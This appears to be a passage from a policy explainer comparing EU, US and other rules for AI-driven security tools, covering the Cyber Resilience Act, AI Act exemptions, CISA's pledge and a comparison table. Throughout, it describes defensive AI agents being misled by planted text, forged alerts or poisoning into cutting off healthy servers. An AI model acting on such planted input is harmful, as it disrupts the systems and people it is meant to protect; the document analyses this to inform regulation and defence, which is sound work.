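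The essential requirements in Annex I of the Act also oblige manufacturers to limit a product's attack surface and to minimise its negative effect on services that other devices or networks provide. The second requirement is relevant to provoked blocking, which Google's risk map leaves out, because a tool that an outsider can easily trick into cutting off a company's servers has such an effect. However, manufacturers apply these requirements based on their own risk assessments, so a manufacturer that has never considered provoked alarms may do nothing about them.

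Annex III lists "important" products, which face stricter checks. The security products on the list fall into two classes.

| Class | Security products included | How the manufacturer shows compliance |
|---|---|---|
| I | Antivirus software, password managers, virtual private networks, systems that collect and analyse security events | Its own assessment if it fully applies recognised standards, otherwise an outside assessment |
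| II | Firewalls, systems that detect or prevent intrusions | An outside assessment or a suitable European certificate |

A product belongs to a class if its core function matches that class's description. An AI malware scanner is therefore in Class I whatever kind of model it uses. The list does not name triage agents. A triage agent sold as part of a system that collects security events would probably fall in Class I, while a separate agent that only comments on another product's alerts might not.

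Two tools that run the same model can face different rules if one is installed on a laptop and the other is used through a web browser. The Act covers remote processing if the manufacturer designed it, or is responsible for its design, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. If the web shop installs a scanner that sends suspicious files to a model on the maker's servers, the Act covers both the scanner and the server-side processing. If the shop instead uses a triage service entirely through a web browser, the service probably falls outside the Act. A separate EU law on network security, the NIS2 Directive, covers many cloud providers, but it regulates how they manage risk and does not require a product to have secure default settings.

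Under the Act as adopted, manufacturers have had to report certain flaws and incidents since 11 September 2026, and the main requirements, including secure defaults, apply from 11 December 2027. Fines for breaking the essential requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The reporting duty could change how companies treat attacks like Friendly Fire, which fell outside the disclosure policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. "Susceptibility" seems broad enough to include a model's tendency to treat planted text as true, even if the code has no bug. But manufacturers have to report a vulnerability only when there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it maliciously, so a demonstration by researchers on their own computers would not trigger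 the duty.

### The gap in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has the most relevant rules for security tools that can be misled, but those rules don't apply to most of these tools. Article 15 will require makers of high-risk AI systems to guard against data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It also covers systems that keep learning and could be corrupted by their own earlier outputs. Article 14 will require human oversight, including a way to stop the system and measures to make its overseers aware of automation bias.

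These duties apply only to AI that the Act classes as "high-risk", which includes AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water or electricity. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals don't create duties, but a maker or a court would rely on this one to interpret "safety component".

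An AI system that shuts off a pump at a waterworks when the pressure becomes dangerous is a safety component and must meet Article 15 of the EU AI Act. A system that cuts off computers that appear to be under an intruder's control isn't a safety component, even though an attacker might trick it into disconnecting the computer that controls the same pump.

One argument for the exemption is that makers of defensive tools have to update them quickly, and lengthy compliance work could leave customers exposed to new attacks. Another is that a malware filter on an office computer at the waterworks has little to do with anyone's physical safety. The case is weaker for a tool that can act on the machines that run the plant, because a wrong action there can cause the physical harm that the high-risk rules are meant to prevent.

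Because of the word "solely", the exemption does not cover a system that both watches for intruders and manages pump pressure. A security tool can also be high-risk for other reasons. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour, which might cover some tools for finding malicious insiders, depending on what the maker says they are for.

Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, including adversarial testing. This testing can improve the model inside a triage agent, but it doesn't cover the agent's permissions, logs or default settings.

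### American policy

The United States has relied more on voluntary commitments. In May 2024, 68 software makers signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge, and the number later passed 250. Each promised to work towards seven goals within a year, such as wider use of multi-factor login, fewer default passwords and clearer reports of flaws. CISA could not penalise companies that fell short. In April 2025, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, two senior advisers who had led the Secure by Design programme, announced that they were leaving the agency. The seven goals deal with conventional software flaws, so a company could meet them all and still ship an AI tool that a log entry can mislead.

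Two US agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency, helped write the May 2026 advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks, but a presidential executive order a month later promoted the use of AI in cyber defence. An executive order directs federal agencies and doesn't by itself bind private companies, so the web shop can follow the more cautious advice.

Both positions respond to real dangers. Intruders with tools like ARTEX move quickly, and a forged alert can lead a defensive tool to cut off a healthy server. Limiting agents to fast, reversible tasks such as short blocks would resolve much of the conflict. The two sides would still disagree about whether an agent should isolate an important machine in the middle of the night when nobody can be reached. The agencies would require approval for such a high-impact action, even if waiting for it did more harm than a mistaken isolation.

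### How the texts compare

| Text | Binding? | Who is responsible | Defaults | Manipulation of AI | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 guidelines | No | Mainly makers | Safest settings built in | Prompt injection and poisoning | Restrict what a model can trigger |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, on agents | No | Developers, vendors and operators | Stop and call a person when uncertain | Prompt injection, poisoning and misleading tools | Approval first if the impact is high |
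| Megas and colleagues, Cyber AI Profile | No, and still a draft | Organisations that build or use AI | No required product settings | Manipulation of defensive AI, by name | Assigned responsibility, and conditions for ending autonomy |
| British code and ETSI standard | Only if a law or contract requires it | Developers, operators and those who control the data | Only the permissions needed | Adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs | Human oversight |
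| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Mainly manufacturers | Secure configuration and a reset | General security duties | Minimise harm to other services |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, but most security tools are exempt | Makers, with some duties for users | No specific rule | Poisoning and evasion | Human oversight and a way to stop |
| CISA's pledge | No | Companies that signed | Fewer default passwords | Not covered | Not covered |

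Buyers can make parts of the voluntary texts binding by writing them into contracts. Megas and colleagues suggest that contracts require vendors to disclose what a tool's model and data cover and to help when an incident involves the tool. The web shop would have to add its own terms to make automatic blocks expire and to limit how many machines a tool may isolate in an hour, because none of these texts requires either.
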